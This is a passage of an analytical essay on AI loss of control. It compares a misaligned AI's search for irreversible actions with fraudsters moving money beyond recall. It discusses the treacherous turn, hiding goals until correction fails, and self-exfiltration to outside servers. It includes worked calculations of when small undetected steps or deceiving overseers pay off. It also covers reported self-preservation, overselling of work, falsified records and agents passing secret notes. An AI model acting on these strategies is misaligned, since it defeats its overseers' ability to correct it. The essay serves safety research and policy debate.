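Bostrom's reasoning supports the premises about lasting effects and correction. If an AI's goal extends into the future, the AI will probably achieve more of it if it still exists to work on it. It also has a reason to stop people from changing the goal, because an AI with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Bostrom thinks this second reason is in a sense more fundamental for software. The survival of any particular copy may not matter to a program that can copy itself, but retraining every copy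 to pursue a different goal would end work on the original one, even if nobody deleted anything.

He also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a cleverer AI would want better things. But it would be more likely to notice these instrumental reasons, including the reason to prefer lasting effects.

Bostrom's own qualifications weaken the prediction. He says we can predict which intermediate goals an agent would pursue, but not its specific actions, and choosing an irreversible channel is a specific action. He also notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to acquire them or faces rivals of similar power, which describes any AI likely to exist soon. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for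 most goals. But he thinks the claim may have little predictive value, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Waiting until correction fails

The same reasoning suggests that a misaligned AI might behave well for a long time. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because its developers could stop it, and starts openly pursuing its own goal once it is too strong for them to stop. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn.

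In the formula, the goal stays the same and *r*, the chance of reversal, changes. Suppose an action would gain the AI 100 if it isn't reversed, and lose it 10 either way. If its developers would reverse the action 95% of the time, the action is worth −5, so the AI doesn't take it. When that chance falls to 5%, the same action is worth 85.

An AI might also think of its harmful plan late. Bostrom imagines one with the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, so its behaviour improves as it becomes more capable. Then it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If the sponsor could still object, the AI might hide the idea until he couldn't.

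Survival isn't essential to the plan either. Bostrom suggests that an AI might let its developers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way to make them trust the successor more. The threat of shutdown would then deter it much less.

Developers can't use a test to distinguish an honest AI from a patient misaligned one if both would pass it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Their companion page, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares testing an AI to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be safe as the real dictator of a country. The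 townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his restraint shows little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could test an AI by trying to trick it into thinking it had a real chance to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that is easy enough to fool, and that a more capable AI could tell a fake opportunity from a real one.

This is a good reason not to treat successful tests as proof, but they still have some value. To pass every test, a misaligned AI would have to realise, before it did anything revealing, that developers might correct it, and then hide its goal consistently. Systems only beginning to plan this way would probably make mistakes that developers might learn from. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow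 humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

### Whether the effect has to last

Today's models may not have goals that extend far enough into the future for the choice of channel to matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes AI systems as having misaligned goals only "insofar as they can be said to have goals at all".

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on its author's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that on hard tasks these models often stopped early, oversold what they had done and sometimes cheated without making it clear. The author attributes this to a mixture of habits that made work look successful during training, and doesn't think it reflects coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. When he asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that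 it hadn't, whereas a model carefully hiding its failures would presumably have lied.

LessWrong commenters on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* agreed about the admissions but were less sure whether the models ever took strategic steps to cover up mistakes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did falsify some of their records, though apparently to pass a test.

An AI whose only goal is to look successful needs its effects to last until someone has graded the work, and it loses nothing if developers reverse them afterward. So we should read *r* as the chance of reversal before the AI achieves its goal. Similarly, a thief no longer cares about a recall once he has spent the money. For an AI with a deadline of an hour, an action that developers can undo tomorrow works as well as an irreversible one and is usually easier.

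This could change with training. Redwood Research describes how models might learn to care about success over increasingly long periods, especially if developers graded long projects after they ended. An AI might then have reason to tamper with evidence in ways that would last until the final grade. Developers also tend to select models that behave well in deployment, so they could favour a model that cheats in training but hides this elsewhere, including one that does so to gain power later.

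Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection, that an AI wouldn't necessarily pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the formula, such concerns raise *k*. An AI that wanted more computing power but also cared about honesty might reject the outside server, however safe it was from reversal.

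Thorstad also thinks that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But this is weak evidence about behaviour, because a model can describe the right action and then take another. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised that their actions were outside their task and took them anyway.

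He mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. His objection is weaker here, because an AI could prefer lasting effects without wanting anything so extreme. It still means we need evidence about what a particular AI values, and can't infer its behaviour from what would be useful to it.

### What counting goals can show

Some researchers have tried to prove that most possible goals favour keeping options open. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a much simplified version, an agent can either shut down or go through a door and choose between two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms. In four of them the reward of 3 is behind the door, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

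Thorstad objects that the count doesn't describe any actual agent. An agent pursues the rewards it has, and we don't know that training picks them even roughly at random. He also shows how easily the count changes by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in the simplified example, the best reward is there in ten cases out of twelve, so the same argument now implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland is another kind of shutdown, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

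*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes an argument that doesn't depend on the count. If an AI has a settled goal that takes time to achieve, and people might override the AI before it finishes, it can expect to achieve less of that goal. This holds for any goal unless the goal itself depends on the overseers or the AI expects their corrections to help. Clark admits that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength, so it doesn't predict what an AI would do.

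Keeping options open can also be a reason to avoid irreversible actions. *Metis AI* (2026) cites a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that when the consequences of an irreversible decision are uncertain, there is value in being able to change course as new information arrives. An AI that published its developers' secrets, for example, could no longer threaten to publish them. *Metis AI* claims that AI systems neglect this value and commit too early, but a capable planner could presumably take it into account.

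Such a planner would prefer actions that it could undo and its developers couldn't. Copying itself to an outside server is one example, because the AI might be able to delete the copy while its developers had no access to it. Cryptocurrency gives a thief much the same advantage, since the thief can send the money back but the victim can't reverse the transfer.

### Telling the channels apart

An AI can plan around reversal only if it knows which actions people can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi found this hard to judge in advance, and an AI would have the same difficulty, especially with effects that depend on institutions, such as whether a bank will honour a recall. But it needs to find only one irreversible channel, and some are obvious, such as sending a secret to a stranger.

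An agent may also recognise that an action is irreversible and still choose as if it weren't. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in agents that moved around simple grid worlds described in text. They estimated what the agents believed about their surroundings partly by asking them and partly by examining the models' internal activity. The models often represented the relevant facts, and the value of each action, more reliably than they acted on them. Because of this gap, clumsy behaviour in a test can also hide how much a model knows.

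### Whether it would resist correction

An AI that isn't sure what it should be aiming for may want people to be able to correct it. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 150. If the action is irreversible, its expected value is 60 − 60, or zero. If an overseer will reverse it whenever it turns out badly, and only then, the expected value is 60. The AI should then choose the reversible channel even if that channel is somewhat worse in other ways.

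Clark accepts that uncertainty about the goal can reverse the incentive in this way, if the AI judges its uncertainty well and the overseers act sensibly. But a misaligned AI could be quite certain about a goal its developers never intended. The developers' corrections would then help the AI only where both wanted the same thing, such as avoiding a crash that would ruin both their plans.

Developers can also train a model directly to avoid irreversible actions. Under the specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should "accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for a reduction in variance" when consequences might be irreversible. If training succeeded, this would work like a higher *k* on every irreversible channel. A misaligned AI might have learned this caution even if its training failed in other respects. But it might not have, because a misaligned AI has by definition failed to learn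 at least some of what its developers wanted.

Another approach, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is to build an AI that has no preference between some outcomes, so that it won't resist shutdown. Clark mentions this proposal, but his argument assumes that an AI can rank every pair of outcomes. The channel formula makes the same assumption, so neither would apply to such an AI.

Experiments suggest that some current models resist being replaced. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which models resisted deactivation, misrepresented their activities and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to a system pursuing a task with tools and some awareness of its situation, not to a survival instinct. Of these behaviors, the copying attempts come closest to choosing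 an irreversible channel. But the test settings were adversarial, so we can't tell how often models would do this in ordinary use.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the role of either a deployed system or its possible replacement, and varied how much better the replacement performed. Deployed models tended to favour keeping themselves when the improvement was small, but did so less often as it grew. In the replacement's role, most models favoured the switch if it brought any improvement, although a consistent judge would give the same answer in both roles.

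The models were most biased when the evidence was ambiguous enough to excuse it, as we'd expect of a strategic adversary. But people also favour themselves in close cases without planning to. The experiment also didn't vary whether anyone could undo the decision, only the quality of the replacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether the unwanted behaviour of existing systems foreshadows a loss of control, although it cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback that developers use to train them.

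### An exit without money

A thief needs to move money beyond reversal so that he can spend it. An AI may never have a reason to buy anything, so cash, casinos and foreign accounts could be useless to it.

Bostrom's argument about resources suggests what might take their place. Computing power would let an AI run faster or for longer, and spare resources could protect what it had already achieved. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to keep checking that it had made exactly 32, and it would do so if it had no other use for them. The *g* in the formula can therefore stand for computing power, access or a surviving copy just as well as for money.

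Some goals, such as destroying a database or revealing a secret, would need no exit because the AI would be finished once it had achieved them. That makes the premise about reaching an exit easier to satisfy. The AI would still need access, since an agent with no outside connection can't send a secret out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so developers can't assume that isolation will hold.

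### Small harms and deceived overseers

An AI might gain more from many small actions that developers could reverse but don't notice. Suppose that instead of copying itself to the outside server, which was worth 55 before the risk of shutdown, it takes computing power in 20 small steps. Each step is worth 5, and together they cost 5. Developers who notice one step look for the others and reverse them all:

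| Chance of noticing each step | Chance of reversing everything | Value of the 20 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 18% | 77 |
| 3% | 46% | 49 |

At 1%, the small steps are better for a misaligned AI than the server, and at 3% they are worse. A developer who is bad at noticing small harms therefore gives the AI little reason to use the irreversible channel. The overselling that Redwood Research describes is this kind of harm. People can correct a misleading report once they know it is misleading, but until then it does as much damage as an uncorrectable one.

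A misaligned AI could also try to influence the people who would order the reversal, rather than change channels. Suppose deceiving its developers subtracts 20 from the quota's value but lowers the chance that they reverse the higher quota from 60% to 10%. The quota is now worth 90 − 5 − 20, or 65, which is again more than the server. If the same deception also covers later actions, the AI subtracts the 20 only once. Clark treats this as a comparison of the resources each option takes. An AI might remove its overseers, obey them, make itself indispensable or influence their decisions, depending on which takes the least.

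Clark argues that even an AI with a benevolent goal could have a reason to influence its overseers. A goal of making people better off rules out killing them, but it doesn't clearly rule out manipulating the few who can override the AI, because their loss is tiny compared with everyone else's welfare. On Clark's assumptions, that loss would deter the AI only if the overseers' share of the population were at least as large as the share of its goal that the AI gained by controlling them. If controlling them gained it 1% of its goal, at least one person in every hundred would have to be an overseer. This threshold depends on how the AI adds up welfare, and on a ratio that Clark sets to one without evidence.

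Deceiving the overseers can make a reversible channel irreversible, as the branch manager's story about casino clients apparently did in Manila. The people deceived may later learn the truth and try again to reverse the action, but by then there may be little left to reverse.

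## Does guarding exits against fraudsters carry over to an AI?

If a misaligned AI might look for actions that nobody can undo, its developers could try to guard against them, as banks do with irreversible transfers. But banks have several advantages over AI developers. They suffer many small losses and can improve their rules after each one, and they can pay victims back. Thieves also usually need money mules and regulated companies to get the money out, and there are few enough ways to do this that banks can watch most of them.

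### Losses small enough to learn from

British customers made about 24,000 claims a month in the first 18 months of the refund rule. If claims arrive independently, chance will usually move the monthly total by less than 1%. A 5% fall would therefore be a clear sign that something had changed, even if banks and regulators disagreed about the cause.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and a new safety rule halves that chance. The probability of ten years with no disaster is 90% without the rule and 95% with it, so we would learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the rule works.

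Everyday AI mistakes are more like fraud. An agent that sometimes refunds the wrong customer will do it often enough for a company to notice and change the agent's permissions.

People can also learn from harms that they can't reverse. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) lists industries where competition once led companies to neglect safety, including steamboats, mining and early aviation. Regulation ended these races by making companies bear the cost of accidents. People couldn't bring back passengers who had died on steamboats, but they could still write better rules for later boats. An irreversible harm is much worse for the defender if it also removes the chance to try again.

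### Harms that no refund restores

A refund makes a fraud victim whole, but no payment will get rid of a stolen copy of a model's weights. Stolen keys become useless once their owner replaces them, while stolen weights lose their value more slowly, as better models appear. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If they are right, a thief's advantage might not last long, but a misaligned AI that had copied itself to an outside server could still do a lot in a few months.

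Refunds also gave British banks a reason to prevent fraud, because the banks had to pay them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan similarly want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm if it could cause more than it can pay for. A company worth $20 billion that caused $100 billion of harm could pay for at most a fifth of it. Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded in 2025 that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little consolation if the company also destroys civilisation.

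### Accomplices and regulated companies

A human accomplice wants a share of the money and may talk to the police, as Rifkin's former associate did. An AI could work with copies of itself, which don't need a commission and might be less likely to inform on it. An AI with enough computing power wouldn't face the shortage of mules that limits fraud.

The owner of the computing power can switch it off. Some harms also require physical materials. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack involves obtaining materials and specialised equipment, as well as practical know-how that is hard to write down. A company that makes DNA to order can screen an order whether a person or an AI placed it, much as an exchange can freeze stolen coins without knowing who stole them.

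Guarding exits carries over quite well for harms like this, but less well for an attack on software, which may need only a network connection.

### Failures that end the contest

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try". He ties this to the moment when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Before that moment, people can survive a misaligned AI's attempt to take over and learn from it, but afterwards their survival depends on what the AI chooses to do.

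Guarding exits limits what an AI can do, so it can help only before that point, perhaps by delaying it. Carlsmith separates four ways in which AI systems could reach it:

| How AI systems could take over | How hard this is to prevent, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| One could do it alone | Possible to prevent, and worth aiming for |
| Several could do it if they coordinated | Harder |
| Several could do it by seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still |
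| Several could do it by seeking power over a longer period, without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to correct each attempt |

Coordination is hard to prevent because developers will probably use some AI systems to guard others. The guards might keep any single system from taking over, but they could also join the system they were guarding and take over with it. A bank has the same problem when an employee helps the thief, as the branch manager did in Manila. Carlsmith suggests denying AI systems private ways to communicate, though he thinks this would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already built themselves a message board without permission.

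Carlsmith thinks a critical try can succeed. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt after learning from similar but less dangerous work. He worries instead that safe tests of an AI may not resemble the dangerous case closely enough, for instance because the AI is trying to mislead its testers.

### When one decision matters little

In *Low-stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines the opposite, a low-stakes situation, as one in which people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. If the AI behaves badly, they can collect more data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

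Christiano's goal is for the total loss, compared with what an aligned AI would achieve, to grow no faster than *mw*√*D*, where *m* is the largest loss one decision can cause, *w* is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect, and *D* is the number it makes altogether. If the AI makes four times as many decisions, this limit only doubles, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. Christiano can derive such a limit only for a simpler kind of learning problem, but expects something similar for neural networks.

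The limit is useful only if *mw*, the damage an AI can do before anyone corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. Some invented cases show how quickly it can grow:

| Agent | Most one decision can cost (*m*) | Decisions before correction (*w*) | Possible damage (*mw*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issues refunds of up to $100 | $100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| The same agent, 100 times as fast | $100 | 100,000 | $10 million |
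| Makes wires of up to $1 million | $1 million | 1,000 | $1 billion |

The R$200 limit on a Pix payment from an unregistered phone reduces *m*, and faster freezes reduce *w*. Developers could similarly limit what an agent can spend, delete or send before someone reviews its work. But correction would have to speed up in proportion to the agent's speed, and if a single decision could kill everyone, no correction would be fast enough.

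Christiano regards dealing with catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem that is harder to define. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. Even if safeguards slowed every big change, an AI could still make things worse through thousands of small steps that people didn't understand. A hold on each step wouldn't help much if reviewers kept approving the steps. Singapore's police have a similar problem when a scam victim still believes in her investment after 30 days.

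### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to keep AI under control much as they have other powerful technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They want society to build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, and to put its main defences outside the AI.

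Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse wouldn't stop much phishing, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief. Email filters, browser warnings and better security on the victim's computer work regardless of who wrote the message, so Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would also protect people from a misaligned AI.

They expect organisations to give AI systems more responsibility only gradually. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. On this view, an AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would first fail in many less important jobs.

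This is a good defense against a clumsy misaligned AI, but a patient one might pass every trial. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which banks can't do with a thief, and can use other AI systems to look for deception. They admit that the value of examining a model depends partly on how much developers invest in learning to do it.

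They also rely on many layers of defence. If five layers each stop 80% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 3,125 gets through. But if one flaw disables four of the layers, one in five gets through, and an adversary would look for that flaw. At RCBC, a branch manager's story was enough to get a hold lifted.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before better measurements settled the question. Astronomers could watch the asteroid without taking any risk, but developers may have to build a more capable AI to find out how it behaves, and they could learn that it is dangerous too late to prevent harm.

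*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Kapoor and Narayanan conclude AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually, when those effects may be gradual only at first. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market but thought AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that limiting who can have powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, but AI has no equivalent, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the controls.

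They admit in the same reply that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that hospitals, schools and power grids will be at real risk. Computer security, their example of success, went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Society could learn from these attacks because it could repair the websites.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, they took a position between safety researchers, who saw mainly an alignment failure, and security specialists, who saw mainly carelessness. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the attack, but also that controlling AI agents isn't a solved problem. The two are now cautiously optimistic that methods will keep up with more capable agents, but only if companies and governments invest enough, which they haven't yet done.

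### Listing the exits in advance

Exit control would be much easier if developers could list every irreversible action and restrict each one. Shu and Wei's list includes using lethal force, shutting down critical infrastructure, issuing binding legal judgments and releasing code that spreads by itself. They would also bar AI systems from directly controlling critical resources, such as computing clusters and privileged passwords, and from expanding their own powers without outside approval.

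They prove that an institution run by humans keeps the most control as long as these limits hold. The result is weaker than it sounds because the proof assumes that nobody breaks the limits, and AI agents may break them. The agents at OpenAI, for example, used Hugging Face's passwords without permission.

Fraud gives little reason to think a list of exits would be complete. The Philippines left casinos out of its money-laundering law until after thieves had used them. Earlier thieves had turned to diamonds and e-gold. Banks and governments could add each new exit to the list after losing money through it, but developers may not get a second chance with an AI. Waghmare and Sufi found that even ordinary tools are hard to classify.

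Precautions can also fail against a known danger. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) says that at least two people had worked out before 1986 how a nuclear reactor of Chernobyl's type could explode in the circumstances in which Chernobyl's later did. Fixing the design seemed too expensive, so the manuals told operators to avoid those circumstances. But to do that, operators needed a number that the control system didn't display, and they had to get it from a computer in another building.

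Narayanan and Kapoor would say that defenders can guard the likely targets without foreseeing every attack. That seems right for biological weapons, where an attacker needs particular materials. For software, developers could lock a broad category, such as all contact with outside addresses, instead of naming each dangerous action. But this interrupts a lot of useful work, as Waghmare and Sufi's session guard would have done.

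### Whether near misses give enough warning

Yudkowsky's critics sometimes accuse him of denying that people can learn from experiments and small failures. Commenters defending his essay reply that everyone agrees people will learn something, and the dispute is over whether they will learn enough. One commenter compares policing a city with the Maginot Line, France's fortified border with Germany. Police who fail to stop a crime can change their methods, but when the Maginot Line failed, France fell and couldn't try again. Fraud control is clearly more like policing, because investigators can also change their methods after a failure.

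Another commenter points out that Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. So having one chance doesn't by itself make failure likely, but the lessons have to come from earlier, less serious events.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicted in February that people would probably not lose control of an AI overnight, which would leave time to notice warning signs. There have been plenty of warning signs recently, but noticing them has been a problem. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reports that two OpenAI employees traced the origins of the Hugging Face break-in to 7 May, more than two months before it happened. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) adds that the agents handed their work to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks.

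Outsiders may learn of incidents even later. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two more that were not disclosed right away, a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It warns that the European duty to report such incidents has important gaps. A bank has to notice a fraud that it must refund, but a company may lose nothing from a near miss until somebody publishes it.

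The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex and tightly connected systems will have accidents even when people try to run them safely. If this is right, we should expect more incidents and more chances to learn from them.

But an AI able to hide its intentions might make fewer failed attempts. Suppose misaligned systems try to escape as soon as they have a 10% chance of success, and each attempt is independent. On average, developers would see nine failures before one succeeded. If the systems waited until they had a 90% chance, the first attempt would succeed nine times out of ten, and developers would see no failure beforehand. The incidents of 2026 came from agents that didn't wait. They show that some systems will reveal themselves early, which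 supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but we can't infer from them how many would wait.

### Whether developers can afford to wait

Holding a suspicious payment for half an hour is a minor inconvenience for most customers, and if the bank wrongly refuses a payment, the customer can usually try again. AI developers face more pressure to avoid delays because a competitor may not wait. Shu and Wei argue that organisations that compete on cost and speed will gradually hand more decisions to AI and weaken human review, though they offer no data.

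Narayanan and Kapoor think competition often favours caution. In self-driving cars, Waymo was careful and became the leader in safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was set to shut down. They believe safety was part of the reason. But they also note that social media companies could neglect safety for years because it was hard to prove which harms their products had caused. Waiting therefore probably puts a company at less of a disadvantage when customers can see who caused an accident.

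Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Anthropic temporarily paused some of its AI training. This is only modest evidence that developers would accept permanent holds, because a short pause after a scandal is easier to justify than a delay every day.

Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with Carlsmith about delay. They oppose lasting restrictions on who can use powerful models, but they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Carlsmith also wants defences to keep improving so that no AI can overpower the rest of the world.

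The time reviewers spend on daily holds depends on how many actions need one. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a person needs six minutes to review each, and 2% are hard to undo. Reviewing only those takes two hours, while reviewing everything takes 100. Most emergencies wouldn't need an exception, because disconnecting a server or freezing an account is reversible and could go ahead without review. But if the company's agents take a million actions a day, reviewing even the 2% would take 250 people eight hours, and the company would have a strong reason to shorten the list of actions that need a hold.
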